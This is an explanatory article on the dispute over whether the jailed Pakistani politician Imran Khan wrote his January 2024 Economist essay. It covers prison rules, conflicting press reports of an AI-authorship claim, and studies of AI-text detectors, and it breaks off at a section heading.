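# The dispute over whether Imran Khan wrote his January 2024 Economist essay

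## The essay and the election it warned about

On 4 January 2024 *The Economist* published an opinion article credited to Imran Khan, a former cricketer who was Pakistan's prime minister from 2018 to 2022 and was in jail when the article came out. It appeared in "By Invitation", the magazine's series for outside contributors, under the headline *Imran Khan warns that Pakistan's election could be a farce*. Pakistan's interim government objected that Khan had not written it. According to press reports, Khan said in jail on 8 January that artificial intelligence had put his dictated points into words, but his party denied that AI had played any part. The dispute mixed four questions that may have different answers: whether the views were Khan's, who composed the sentences, whether software helped, and whether Khan approved the text.

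### Khan, his party and the delayed election

Khan founded Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), which came to power in the 2018 election. His rivals said the army had helped it win. By early 2022 he had fallen out with the generals, reportedly over who should be the next army chief. That April, the opposition parties joined forces and removed him in a no-confidence vote. International Crisis Group's *Pakistan* (2024), a briefing the conflict-research organisation published two days before the 2024 election, reports that Khan then quit parliament, called his supporters onto the streets to demand an early election, and accused the army chief of colluding with the opposition and the United States.

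On 9 May 2023 paramilitary troops arrested Khan on corruption charges at the Islamabad High Court. His supporters attacked military sites in several cities. They ransacked the army corps commander's house in Lahore and tried to storm army headquarters in Rawalpindi, and at least eight people died in two days of clashes with police. Khan was out on bail by 11 May, but the authorities continued their crackdown on PTI and arrested hundreds of party workers. By the end of the month more than 70 of its leaders, including former cabinet members, had left the party.

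Khan's long imprisonment began on 5 August 2023, when an anti-corruption court convicted him of concealing the proceeds of gifts from the Toshakhana, the state depository for foreign governments' gifts to Pakistani officials, and sentenced him to three years. The election commission then disqualified him from public office for five years. The Islamabad High Court suspended the sentence at the end of August but left the conviction in place. Khan stayed in jail because investigators had by then arrested him in another case, over his handling of a classified diplomatic cable. When the Supreme Court granted him bail in the cable case on 22 December, further corruption cases and charges arising from 9 May kept him in jail. He is still in Adiala Jail in Rawalpindi, where a medical team visited him in early December 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Imran Khan gets Blood Pressure, Cholesterol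 and Eye Check-Ups at Adiala Jail* (2026).

The election should have come sooner. Khan's successor, Shehbaz Sharif, dissolved the lower house of parliament in August 2023, a few days before its term ended. An unelected caretaker government, required by law to stay impartial and keep to routine business, took over until the vote. After an early dissolution, the constitution allows 90 days for an election. But Sharif's government had just approved a new census, and the election commission said it needed at least four months to update voter rolls and redraw constituencies. The commission set a date, 8 February 2024, only after the Supreme Court stepped in.

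PTI entered the campaign at a serious disadvantage. Election officials rejected Khan's nomination papers on 30 December, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site. They also rejected the papers of more than 600 other PTI candidates. The election commission told the Supreme Court that its officials had accepted about three quarters of the party's nominations, 598 of 843 for the National Assembly and 1,398 of 1,777 for the provincial assemblies. Crisis Group points out that this average doesn't show that scores of party leaders were rejected, though appeal tribunals later overturned most of the rejections.

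The commission also took away PTI's election symbol, a cricket bat, on 22 December, ruling that the party had broken its own constitution in its internal elections. The case was still in the courts when the essay appeared, and PTI lost the symbol for good on 13 January. This was a serious blow to the party because more than 40 per cent of Pakistanis cannot read, and they identify candidates by their symbols, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan must ensure free and fair elections to avert a meltdown* (2024).

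### What the essay claimed

The essay is in the first person. On 8 January Khan told reporters that he owned it, according to the Pakistani daily Dawn, so its claims can be attributed to him whoever wrote it.

Khan begins by arguing that the caretaker governments are "constitutionally illegal" because no election was held within 90 days of the assemblies' dissolution. His dates are right. The deadline for the national vote passed in November, and caretakers had been running two of the four provinces, Punjab and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, since Khan had PTI's own governments there dissolved in January 2023. It is less clear that missing the deadline made the caretakers illegal. The Supreme Court had ordered the government to ensure "uninterrupted elections" on the February date, which suggests that the judges cared more about getting a vote held than about declaring the interim administration void.

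Khan doubts that the national vote will happen at all because of what happened in the same two provinces. He writes that the Supreme Court ordered elections there within three months and that they never took place. Crisis Group confirms the main points for Punjab, where the federal government refused to provide money or security personnel. Many observers had shared his doubt during the autumn. There was less reason for it by January, because the court had got the commission to set a firm date, and the vote took place on 8 February.

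Khan argues that the election would be the "farce" of the headline even if it took place, because every party except PTI could campaign. Most of PTI's leaders were in jail or in hiding, and those still free could not hold even local meetings of party workers without trouble from the police. He blames the establishment, the Pakistani term for the army, the security agencies and the civil bureaucracy as a political force. He says it acted out of fear of PTI's popularity, and cites a December poll that put the party's support at 66 per cent.

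Outside observers' findings support much of this. Crisis Group found that the caretakers in Punjab and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa often refused PTI permission for public meetings even when courts had approved them. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judged eight days before polling that the election seemed set to be neither fair nor free. The caretakers denied favouring the Sharifs' party, the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz, according to Aaj English TV's *Imran Khan writes opinion piece 'by invitation' in lead British daily*.

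Khan is imprecise when he accuses the election commission of rejecting PTI's candidates. *Imran Khan Claims Feb. 8 Elections in Current Scenario Will Only Yield Political Instability*, from the Pakistani news site The Standard, called the accusation misleading because returning officers had rejected the candidates, and many had already won on appeal. But the commission had appointed those officers from the civil bureaucracy, so the correction weakens his case less than it seems to.

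Khan's most contested claim is that the establishment removed him in 2022 "under pressure from America", because Washington disliked his independent foreign policy and his refusal to provide bases for its forces. His evidence is the diplomatic cable from his court case, which Pakistanis call the cipher. In it, Pakistan's ambassador to the United States reported a conversation he had in Washington that March with a State Department official. Khan concluded from the cable that the official wanted parliament to vote him out, "or else", and parliament did so within weeks. He adds that the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, had been working on PTI's allies and backbenchers for months.

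The Friday Times' "Joke Of An Election Would Only Lead To Further Political Instability", which gives the fullest account of the essay, notes that Khan had softened his position somewhat. He had earlier presented the cable as proof of a plot, but in the essay he says only what he believes the message meant. Crisis Group also treats the meeting and the cable as real. The dispute is over what the official meant to convey and whether it had anything to do with the vote.

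On the day of publication, a reporter at the U.S. State Department's daily briefing asked about the article and its claim about military bases. The spokesman, Matthew Miller, called Khan's accusations "baseless", according to the transcript in the department's *Department Press Briefing* (2024). Pakistan's military had repeatedly rejected the story, as had the former ambassador and Pakistan's National Security Council. Donald Lu, the American official at the centre of it, later told a congressional subcommittee that it was a "conspiracy theory, lie and complete falsehood", The Standard reported.

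In a note at the end of the essay, The Economist told readers that Pakistan's government and the State Department denied Khan's allegations of American interference in Pakistani politics, and that the Pakistani government was prosecuting him under the Official Secrets Act. The prosecution was over the same cable, so the note also showed readers that Khan had a personal stake in how they understood the cable.

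The government and the military say that Khan and his supporters conspired to incite a mutiny on 9 May. Khan calls the riots that day a "false-flag operation", meaning that someone else staged the arson at military sites so that PTI would take the blame. He argues that the several thousand arrests, abductions and criminal charges that followed within 48 hours must have been prepared in advance. This argument is weak, because security forces that had watched PTI's protests for a year could have moved quickly after a riot that nobody in the state had planned. Crisis Group also describes attacks in which senior party figures often led the crowds.

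Khan began making the false-flag claim in May 2023, within about a week of the riots, although The Friday Times took it to be new. He had at first described the riots as a natural reaction to his arrest, but then blamed plainclothes agents. A new accusation in the essay would have pointed to a fresh contribution from Khan's cell, but this one had been in the newspapers for more than seven months and could have come from anyone who followed him.

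Khan's remaining claim is that Nawaz Sharif, Shehbaz's brother and Khan's main rival, had made a deal with the establishment, which would support his acquittal and back him at the polls. Khan describes this as his "belief". Sharif had returned from Britain in October 2023 after four years away, and by mid-December the Islamabad High Court had cleared him in both of his outstanding corruption cases. Khan's grounds are circumstantial: the courts cleared Sharif, while Khan's own nomination papers were rejected. The suspicion was common, and Chatham House called Sharif the army's reported favourite, but neither that description nor the acquittals show that anyone made a deal. The military denied trying to keep Khan out of the election, according to Arab News' *Not for US to dictate Pakistan 'exact specifics' for elections*.

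Khan ends the essay with an appeal for free and fair elections, which he presents as the only way out of Pakistan's crises. The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes this passage at length.

### How the text left the jail

Prison rules made it difficult to send an essay out of a cell by letter, the obvious route. Under the rules in Geo News' *Did incarcerated Imran Khan write 'ghost article' for British publication?*, staff examine prisoners' letters, and the superintendent can withhold them or delete passages. The rules also restrict letters to "private and domestic affairs", so an attack on the army and the courts could hardly have gone through openly.

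Khan could get spoken words out of jail more easily than written ones. Dawn reported on 5 January that only his lawyers and family had had access to him since he went to jail. The Islamabad High Court had widened that access slightly in the last days of December. Over the government's objections, it let PTI's lawyers consult him about the election and let the party's new chairman, Gohar Ali Khan, see him under the superintendent's supervision, according to The Standard's *IHC Allows Imran Khan to Meet PTI Leaders for Election Meetings*. Some journalists covering hearings inside the prison could also question Imran Khan. He had reached the public from jail before. He had recently written to the chief justice, and in December his party had broadcast a speech in an AI-made copy of his voice.

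The Economist reportedly disclosed little. The Standard wrote that the magazine had received the piece from "sources" close to Khan. This account is second-hand and the sources are unnamed, but it suggests that a text of some kind came from Khan's side.

Party sources at first insisted to Dawn that the words were Khan's and were reluctant to discuss how they might have reached the magazine. By 9 January, sources close to Khan had given Dawn a different account. They said that Khan had shared the details with visitors, and that the visitors may have passed them to someone at the magazine who compiled them into an article. They added that the facts in it were already available on social media.

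This is hard to reconcile with the earlier insistence that the words were Khan's own. If someone at the magazine worked his points into an article, that person chose much of the wording. The sources' "may have" also suggests that they were guessing about the handover.

### The first readers

The essay spread quickly. It was behind a paywall, so PTI supporters passed around screenshots and an Urdu translation, and some shared an AI-generated video of Khan reading it aloud, according to an agency report in the Indian newspaper OrissaPost. By 9 January the magazine's official X account had reposted the piece at least seven times. Dawn put the views of those posts at over 25 million, while Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, gave 2.5 million. Dawn printed its figure in two separate reports, so it seems more likely that Samaa misplaced a decimal point. Both figures count views of posts on X, and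 far fewer people must have read the essay itself.

People immediately questioned whether Khan had written the essay. Dawn's first report mentioned observers who doubted it was his, and many others who found its tone and content consistent with his views. The Standard's *Interim Government to Seek Clarity on U.K. Publication Essay* also described critics who doubted he had written it, but added that the content undeniably matched what he had been saying for a year.

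Both reactions could be right. Khan had made most of these accusations many times in public, so their presence in the essay is good evidence that the views were his. It is very weak evidence about who put them into polished English, because anyone with copies of his speeches could have done that. On 5 January the caretaker information minister, Murtaza Solangi, sided with the doubters and announced that the government would write to The Economist's editor.

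## The government's objection that Khan did not write it

Between 5 and 8 January 2024, Solangi, a former journalist, argued that Khan had not written the essay and that *The Economist* had misled its readers. His reported statements from those four days did not mention AI. He first made an accusation about AI on 9 January, after Khan's remarks in jail.

### Solangi's statements from 5 to 8 January

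Solangi previewed his letter to the editor in a thread on X on Friday 5 January. According to APP's *Govt taking up issue of ‘ghost article’ with The Economist*, a report from Pakistan's state news agency, he asked how the editors had decided to publish the essay, how they had judged its legitimacy and credibility, and whether they had ever run such "ghost articles" by jailed politicians from other countries. In the last question, he assumed the point in dispute by treating the essay as a ghost article before the editors had explained where it came from.

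In the same thread he called it "puzzling and disconcerting" that a respected publication had printed an article in the name of a jailed convict. Dawn also quoted him as saying that convicts would always use the chance to air "one-sided grievances" if they were free to write to the media.

Solangi was harsher in a television interview the same day. He said the letter would express regret that the magazine had tarnished its image with "scandalous content", and would ask how it had got the text from a convicted man in jail. Aaj News' *Solangi claims Imran Khan didn’t pen piece in British daily* (2024) also reported his main evidence, that government investigations had found no such article had come out of Adiala Jail. But he conceded that nobody had established who wrote it, so his conclusion that Khan was not the author rested on his belief that no text had left the prison.

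Solangi then gave The News, a Pakistani daily, a different account of the investigation. On Friday he had announced what investigations had found, but now he only presumed that another government was carrying one out, saying that Adiala came under the Punjab government and so the province "must be investigating this matter". He also said, in The News' *Do prison rules allow Imran to write article in foreign publication*, that an article Khan sent "following due process and the jail manual" would be publishable, but that according to his information Khan had written no such article. The interview had been published by 8 January, when Tariq Butt repeated its contents in the Emirati newspaper Gulf Today.

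On 8 January Solangi narrowed the complaint on state television. He said that writing an article or a book in jail was "not an issue", and that the government objected because the former PTI chairman had not written this one. APP's *Govt has reservations ‘ghost article’ published by The Economist* adds that Solangi again denied any such content had leaked from the jail to a media organisation.

Over the four days Solangi had complained that a magazine should not publish a convict, that the text had bypassed prison procedure, and that Khan was not the author. The last complaint fits poorly with the other two, because if Khan had nothing to do with the essay, no convict had written to the press and no prisoner had evaded the rules on letters.

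### Whether a magazine may publish a prisoner

On 8 January, Solangi dropped the complaint about publishing a convict, saying that writing from jail was not the issue. The complaint had always been weak because Khan, though convicted, had founded one of the country's largest parties, and readers had an obvious interest in what he thought a month before an election.

The Standard pointed out that media outlets have long published such people while they are in prison, and named Nelson Mandela's prison letters and the essays of the Turkish writer Ahmet Altan. Altan is the closer parallel, because he was still in prison when his essays came out, whereas the collected edition of Mandela's letters appeared long after his release. Dawn reported that Khadija Shah, a fashion designer and member of Khan's own party, the PTI, had also recently written open letters from jail.

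Khan's essay was one-sided, but so are most guest essays, and The Economist had dealt with this in the usual way, with its editor's note. These precedents show that editors may print a prisoner's work, but they have no bearing on whether Khan wrote this essay.

### What the prison rules allowed

The complaint about procedure had more substance. Rule 265 of the Pakistan Prison Rules 1978 covers "superior class" prisoners, who are held in better conditions than ordinary inmates. It allows them one letter and one meeting with visitors a week, and they may swap one for the other. No more than six people may visit at a time. The rule forbids political discussion at these meetings. Letters must be limited to private matters and may not mention politics, other prisoners or the running of the prison.

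The rule also covers publication. If anyone publishes what a prisoner said at an interview, or the substance of a prisoner's letter, the prisoner, not the publisher, loses some or all of the privilege, according to the text that the legal charity Justice Project Pakistan keeps online. The rule therefore applies whether a prisoner's words reach print through a conversation or a letter.

Khan could not have taken up Solangi's offer to accept an article sent through due process, because the superintendent who checked Khan's letters could not have approved a political essay.

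The federal minister also had no authority to investigate the jail. *The Prisons Act, 1894*, the colonial-era law behind the rules, defines a prison as a place used under the orders of a provincial government, and the jail is in Rawalpindi, in Punjab. The act also lets provinces make their own prison rules. Later in 2024, it was the Punjab Home Department that stopped all meetings with prisoners for two weeks, citing security threats, according to Dawn's *Sher Afzal Marwat laments, challenges British era rule restricting political meetings*. The minister could write to a foreign editor, but he depended on Punjab for information about what had happened inside the prison. Caretakers ran both governments at the time of the essay, so rival parties were not checking each other's claims.

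Sher Afzal Marwat, a PTI leader, challenged the ban on political talk in court after jail officials cited Rule 265 to defend not letting visitors see Khan. At the end of October 2024 a judge of the Islamabad High Court ruled in Marwat's favour. Mahmood (2024), in *IHC allows political talk with prisoners*, reports the court's reasoning that a province may make only rules consistent with the Prisons Act, and that nothing in the act prohibits political discussion or permits a blanket ban on any subject.

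Punjab had argued that political talk could disrupt discipline. The judge called this "empty rhetoric". According to Business Recorder, he wrote that the same reasoning would let a prison refuse to feed inmates well in case they grew strong enough to overpower a guard. After Punjab appealed, a larger bench suspended his ruling and restored the ban until a final judgment, Aaj News reports in *IHC restores ban on prisoners’ political discussions*. The ban was in force in January 2024, so if Khan dictated political points to a visitor, he probably broke it.

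The government's strongest complaint was that Khan had broken the rules by dictating the essay, but Solangi could hardly press it without accepting that the essay came from Khan.

### What the jail's evidence could show

The fullest official case came from Mian Farooq Nazeer, the inspector general of Punjab's prisons. He said that staff monitored Khan's quarters around the clock with cameras and "other secret devices", and that officers searched his visitors and even the guards at the start and end of each shift. Nazeer said Khan could have books, which staff checked first, but no pen or paper. The Express Tribune's *Imran didn’t write any article, claims official* (2024) quotes his conclusion that Khan had no way to write something in jail and get it out.

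Nazeer also said that the camera footage showed no written material leaving the cell. He concluded from this that someone else had written and published the article without Khan's involvement, according to Dunya News' *IG Prisons denies claims PTI founder penned article from prison*.

If his description was accurate, Khan probably did not write out the essay in his cell, which supports part of Solangi's case. But it does not follow that the essay was written "without his involvement". Cameras and guards can catch a sheet of paper being passed or carried out, but they cannot stop a visitor from remembering what Khan said and writing it down outside.

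Khan gave such an account on 8 January, the day the Tribune published Nazeer's statement. He told reporters at a hearing inside the jail that he had given verbal guidelines for the column and had "verbally dictated" it, Dawn reported. His answer was an example of the gap in the official argument, since he spoke it inside Adiala and it was in the news the same day without his having to send out a page.

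The rules also allowed private conversation. Khan was being kept in jail by unfinished cases, so the rules for prisoners awaiting trial appear to have applied to him. These prisoners may communicate "orally or in writing" with relatives, friends and lawyers. Under Rule 566, in JPP's text, a prison official must be able to see such a prisoner's meeting with a lawyer but not hear it. Rule 568 requires the superintendent to forward a prisoner's confidential written instructions to a lawyer without disclosing them to anyone else. Sending a political essay this way would have abused the rule, since an essay is not a legal instruction, but the jail still could not honestly claim to know everything Khan told his lawyers.

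None of this proves that he dictated the essay. If visitors were thoroughly searched, one of them could more easily have carried out a list of points than several pages of finished sentences. The jail's records could have narrowed the possibilities, because Rule 550 requires staff to enter every interview in a register and every letter on the prisoner's individual record, called a "history ticket". Those entries would have shown who met Khan before 4 January, though not what he told them. Nazeer is not reported to have cited these records.

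Later events also cast doubt on his account of a sealed prison. In August 2024 the authorities arrested Muhammad Akram, a former deputy superintendent at Adiala, on suspicion of helping Khan communicate with people outside. They also transferred several other jail officials, according to The News' *Can transfers alone deter ‘facilitation’ to Imran in jail?* (2024). The News was still asking that summer how Khan's articles had got out. Khan had earlier criticised Akram's removal and called him "honest", The Standard reported. The claims that prison staff had helped Khan were allegations, and no report connects Akram to the Economist essay.

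### PTI's reply and the magazine's silence

Raoof Hasan, PTI's information secretary, told The News that the piece was not ghost-written and that Khan had written it himself. He added that no other political leader of the day, including Nawaz Sharif and former president Asif Ali Zardari, matched Khan's intellect. This comparison did not explain how the text had reached London. If Hasan meant that Khan had physically written the essay, Khan's own account of dictating it contradicts him.

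The magazine told readers, in the line under the headline of Khan's essay, that the former prime minister "writes from prison". If he dictated the piece, or only supplied its points, that line was imprecise at best. Solangi fairly asked how the editors had checked that the text was Khan's and what they knew about how it was written. The Standard summed up his complaint as whether the magazine had misled readers through a false attribution, which is the central issue in *Imran Khan Claims he 'Dictated' Essay for 'The Economist'*. Khan's statement that he owned the column answers much of this, since politicians often put their names to words that others have drafted, but it does not show what the editors knew when they published.

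It is unclear whether the government sent its letter. *Pakistan writes to The Economist over article by former PM Imran Khan*, from the legal news service JURIST, treats it as sent on 5 January. But on 9 January Solangi told an interviewer, "We will write a letter to them". He was better placed to know, so the letter had probably not been sent by then. In the same interview, he accused the magazine of reposting the essay to win popularity with PTI's online supporters, according to Aaj News' *Info minister bashes British daily for reposting Imran Khan’s article multiple times* (2024). On another programme he called on the magazine to reveal the real author, according to Radio Pakistan's *Article in 'The Economist' linked to former PTI Chairman is ghost column* (2024).

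APP's *Article's publication against core values of journalism* also quotes him as saying that the essay was as much a ghost as Khan's posts on X. The comparison does little to help his case, because Khan had no internet access in jail and other people must have been posting for him, but that alone does not show whether Khan had approved the words.

No public reply from The Economist has come to light, nor has any report of what happened to the letter. The Punjab government does not appear to have published the findings of an inquiry either, so Nazeer's statement is the closest thing to a result.

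Both sides have since complained about foreign coverage of Khan. In November 2025, PTI demanded a full public apology from The Economist over an article about the influence of Khan's wife, Bushra Bibi, on his decisions in office. The party called the article "recycled propaganda" and threatened legal action, according to Dawn's *PTI rebuffs allegations against Imran, Bushra, seeks apology from writers and publication*.

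On 29 August 2026 the information ministry, by then under an elected government, urged foreign media to rely on "documented facts" about Khan's imprisonment. It was responding to reports that he was in solitary confinement and without proper medical care. The ministry counted about 198 meetings and more than 900 visitor entries since he went to jail, according to The Express Tribune's *Info ministry urges foreign media to reflect 'documented facts'* (2026).

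## How the claim of AI authorship arose

On Monday 8 January 2024, four days after the essay came out, Khan attended hearings in two corruption cases inside Adiala Jail and then talked informally with journalists in the courtroom. The claim that AI wrote the essay comes from this conversation. The journalists asked him about the essay, and he also told them that a new speech of his would appear on social media the following week. He made a remark about artificial intelligence, but press reports disagree about whether he was talking about the essay or the speech.

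### What Khan told the reporters

Dawn published one version on its website that day. It quoted his statement that he owned the column and had "verbally dictated" it, and linked his remark that this was "the age of artificial intelligence" to the news of the speech. The Express Tribune's *Govt hardens stance on 'ghost article'* (2024) printed the same quotations the next day. Neither article reported that AI had written the essay.

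Geo News' *'Today is an era of AI'* is the most useful account, because the channel's own reporter asked Khan about both the article and his coming speech. Khan said he had written the article, explaining that he had dictated it. Asked whether the speech would be audio or video, he replied, "Today is an era of artificial intelligence." The Standard also reports the remark as his answer to that question. The answer was natural, since PTI had broadcast a speech in a clone of his voice only weeks earlier. Daily Ausaf's *Imran Khan will virtually address the public next week* also links the remark to the speech, and adds that Khan said he had not submitted the article in writing.

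Dawn's print edition of 9 January gave a different account. It opened with Khan's "surprising claim" that the essay was "AI-generated". Further down, it reported him as saying that he had not written the piece himself and that AI had put points he dictated into words. Aaj News' *Imran says Economist article was written using artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise reported that AI tools had turned his dictated points into an article.

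Perhaps someone combined two answers, "I dictated it" and "this is the era of AI", into "I dictated points and AI wrote them up". Or perhaps Khan said both things and some reporters left one out.

Several details suggest a mix-up. Khan made the AI remark in response to a question from Geo's reporter about the speech. The reports also quote him directly on the column being his, on dictating it and on the era of AI, but they paraphrase the claim that AI wrote the essay, quoting only the term "AI-generated". Dawn became more cautious in a new article later on 9 January. It stated plainly that Khan had said he dictated the essay, then added that "it was also reported" that he had credited AI. Dawn had published that report itself, but it neither corrected the claim nor stood by it.

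Dawn's print report, however, describes a specific way of working, in which Khan dictated points and AI turned them into a finished text. A reporter would have had to misunderstand Khan quite badly to get that from a quip about audio and video. Several journalists were talking to him at once, so Geo's account may cover only part of the conversation. Aaj's report adds less support than it seems to, because it cites Dawn for other details and may have taken this one from Dawn too. Daily Times likewise adds little to Geo's account, because it credits its version to The News, Geo's sister newspaper. OyeYeah's *Imran Khan's The Economist article was not written by AI, PTI clarifies* (2024) included both versions without noting the difference.

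A mix-up is the more likely explanation, but the reports do not rule out that Khan did say AI had written up his points. If he did, he would have been repeating what a visitor had told him. He had no internet access and, according to the prisons chief, no pen or paper, so he could hardly have watched anyone turn his points into an essay.

### From "dictated points" to "AI-generated"

Dawn's print report said that Khan supplied the points and software put them into words, but it also used the label "AI-generated". A reader who saw only that label would have no reason to think Khan had supplied anything. Neo Network, a Pakistani news outlet, repeated both descriptions and, like Dawn, treated them as the same.

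On 9 January, Solangi wrote on X that Khan "admits that he didn't write the article and it was AI generated". He did not mention the dictation or Khan's statement that he owned the piece. He added that PTI's current chairman did not endorse the essay's "anti-establishment and anti-American contents", and that the party's overseas supporters, some "semi-literate anchors" and The Economist were "jubilant over AI generated shenanigans". ARY News' *'PTI founder admitted article in The Economist was AI generated'* (2024) carried the post in full and treated Khan's admission as established. The headline of the state broadcaster's report, Radio Pakistan's *Former PTI Chairman admits recent article in Economist not written by him* (2024), also treated the admission as established.

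Solangi called the remark an admission, implying that Khan had conceded the government's case. But Solangi had said on Monday that no such content had left the jail, and the report he was now relying on described Khan dictating it from there. The report supported Solangi only on the narrower point that Khan had not composed the sentences. The comment about the current chairman, Gohar Ali Khan, had no bearing on authorship, because Gohar could reject what Imran Khan had said without casting doubt on whether Imran Khan had said it.

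Some journalists directed questions at The Economist. According to OyeYeah, Gharidah Farooqi wrote on X that the article was now proven to be "ghost writing" and asked what such a reputable publication had to say. Omar Quraishi asked sarcastically whether the magazine had started accepting AI-generated submissions. Noreen Shams asked whether readers could believe machine-generated facts.

Farooqi's conclusion confuses two meanings of "ghost". A ghostwriter normally works for the named author, who approves the text. By "ghost article", Solangi meant one that Khan had nothing to do with. If software wrote up Khan's points and he accepted the result, it was ghostwriting in the ordinary sense, and Solangi's original charge was wrong. Quraishi's question was fair, but an aide could have sent the magazine a finished draft without mentioning how it was made.

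PTI replied the same day with a statement, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Imran’s essay not AI-generated, clarifies PTI* (2024), that Khan had authored the piece. The party denied that it had been compiled by "artificial means including artificial intelligence" and asked newspapers to print the clarification as prominently as the original reports.

The party's denial is firm about AI but vague about everything else. The party disputed press reports about the "mode of publication" but did not otherwise explain how the essay reached London or say what Khan had told the reporters. "Authored" could cover anything from dictating every sentence to giving an aide a list of topics. Party officials were more likely than Khan to know whether anyone had used software, though by 9 January they had an obvious motive to deny it. The denial is a little more credible because they had shown no embarrassment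 about using AI for his speech in December. But admitting to AI in a signed essay that a minister was already calling a fake would have harmed them more than admitting to it in the speech.

### The rival accounts of composition

By the evening of 9 January, four accounts of how the essay was written were circulating. They differed most on who chose its words.

| Account | Whose views | Who chose the words | Software | Khan's approval |
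|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan dictated it (Khan, quoted by Dawn) | Khan's | Khan, if he dictated sentences; someone else, if he gave only guidelines | Not mentioned; PTI denied any AI | Stated on 8 January |
| AI wrote up his points (Dawn's print edition, Aaj News) | Khan's | Mostly the software, with whoever instructed it and edited the result | Yes | Stated on 8 January |
| Visitors passed on his remarks and someone at the magazine compiled them (sources close to Khan, in Dawn) | Khan's, from statements made at different times | The compiler | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
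| Khan had no part in it (Solangi) | Not Khan's, or copied from his public statements | An unknown writer | Not mentioned until 9 January | None |

The first three accounts are compatible. Khan could have dictated points to a visitor, who gave them to an aide, who used a chatbot to produce a draft that the magazine then edited. The word "dictated" doesn't rule this out, because Khan reportedly used it alongside "guidelines", which would be unnecessary if he had dictated finished sentences. Only Solangi's account conflicts with the others, and it requires Khan to have taken responsibility for a stranger's essay.

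It is also unclear how fully Khan approved the essay. Four days after publication, when millions of people had already seen posts about it, he told reporters that he owned the column. None of the reports mentions anyone reading him the finished text beforehand. He may have approved every line, or he may have known the essay only by description and accepted it because it made the points he would have made.

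Dawn asked Usama Khilji, a digital rights expert, about the AI claim. He had some doubts about it, though the paper does not give his reasons. He thought the substance of the article mattered more than whether Khan had written it exactly as published, someone had used AI on his notes, or close aides had edited it. He said AI was a tool that could help with writing.

Much of the essay is correct no matter who wrote it. The election was late, and PTI could not campaign freely. But other passages are personal testimony, which carries weight only if it comes from Khan. In them, he says he believes Nawaz Sharif made a deal with the establishment, and he describes his own solitary confinement. An anonymous essay making the same arguments would hardly have drawn as much attention, so readers had a good claim to an accurate byline.

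Most readers would probably accept a politician's byline on a draft that an aide wrote and he approved, but they may not accept one on a draft written by AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Americans said they would trust a news article less if they knew AI had written it. The researchers also ran about 45,000 opinion pieces from three leading American newspapers through Pangram, a commercial detector. The share it flagged for AI use rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025, and many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guest contributors.

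Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors submitting an article to state how they used AI. An honest statement from whoever submitted Khan's essay would have spared The Economist much of this argument.

### Why a detector could not settle it

The press reports do not mention anyone running the essay through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from the wording alone whether software wrote a text. The best current detectors are good at telling wholly human writing from wholly AI-generated writing, and some also do well at identifying AI-edited text. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores each word for AI editing. It reached 0.916, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, when sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. But Khan's essay probably passed through several hands, including the magazine's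 editors, and mixed texts like that are much harder to interpret.

An AI detector could flag the essay even if an aide wrote it from Khan's dictation and used a chatbot only to tidy the English. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish 300 human-written texts to different degrees and tested detectors on the results. One older detector, GLTR, flagged about 7 per cent of the untouched texts, but 41 per cent of those to which GPT-4o had made only "extremely minor" changes. Another flagged 48 per cent of texts with minor polishing and 52 per cent of those with major polishing, so its results gave almost no indication of how much the software had done. Speeches were flagged most often of the six kinds of text, so an essay that began as dictation, as Khan's may have, could be especially prone to flagging.

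Newer detectors have the same weakness. The detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026), built for scientific writing, flagged between 17 and 42 per cent of peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished, even at a setting that wrongly flagged only 0.005 per cent of purely human texts. A positive result for Khan's essay could therefore mean that AI wrote it or that someone used AI to clean up the grammar.

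A negative result would be no easier to interpret, because human editing can make AI-generated text harder to detect. *Beemo* (2024) found that moderate changes by expert editors could confuse detectors. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, professional writers edited AI-generated texts, and the AI score fell in 97 per cent of cases, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Human editing can also change an AI detector's result for a text that no software has touched. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers with professionally edited versions. Of the originals from 2018 to 2022, mostly written before ChatGPT, the 13 detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from almost none to all. Editing cut one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent and raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. In a much smaller test,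 human editing hardly changed the results of Bao and colleagues' newer detector, so better tools may overcome this problem.

Some researchers now try to identify who planned a text as well as who worded it, which is closer to the question about Khan. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng et al., 2026) analyses how a text's clauses connect, on the theory that an editor changes the phrasing but keeps the original writer's line of argument. Its method sorts texts into human, AI, AI-polished human and human-edited AI, and correctly identified about 83 per cent on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that generated text has a recognisable pattern, including a more varied vocabulary, which AI editing of human text does not reproduce. The study did not test AI-generated text that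 people had then edited, which is what Khan's essay would be if Dawn's print report is right.

A politician's spoken points written up by software don't quite fit any of these categories. The software would have arranged and worded the argument, so a good detector would classify the text as AI-generated, even though the points would still be Khan's. No detector could show whether he had approved the result. Bao and colleagues warn that their method cannot establish authorship or provenance with certainty.

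Records of how the essay was made could help settle much more of the dispute. The Economist probably has the message that delivered the essay, the text as it arrived and its editors' changes. If a complete draft arrived from outside, nobody at the magazine compiled the essay from a visitor's recollections. If only notes arrived, the party's claim that Khan wrote the piece would look much weaker.

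A visitor's notes or a recording would show whether Khan dictated sentences or listed points, and the jail's interview register could confirm the visit. If someone used a chatbot, the saved conversation would show their prompts and its replies, although a missing conversation would prove little, since people delete them. Showing that Khan approved the text before publication would require a dated message or a credible witness who had read it to him.

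## The party's AI voice speeches and the fakes of Khan

PTI had been much more open about an earlier message from Khan's cell. On 17 December 2023, less than three weeks before the essay came out, it broadcast a speech in a clone of his voice and labelled the voice as artificial. It did the same after the February election. By then, other people were circulating fake recordings of Khan without labels or consent.

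### The speech of 17 December 2023

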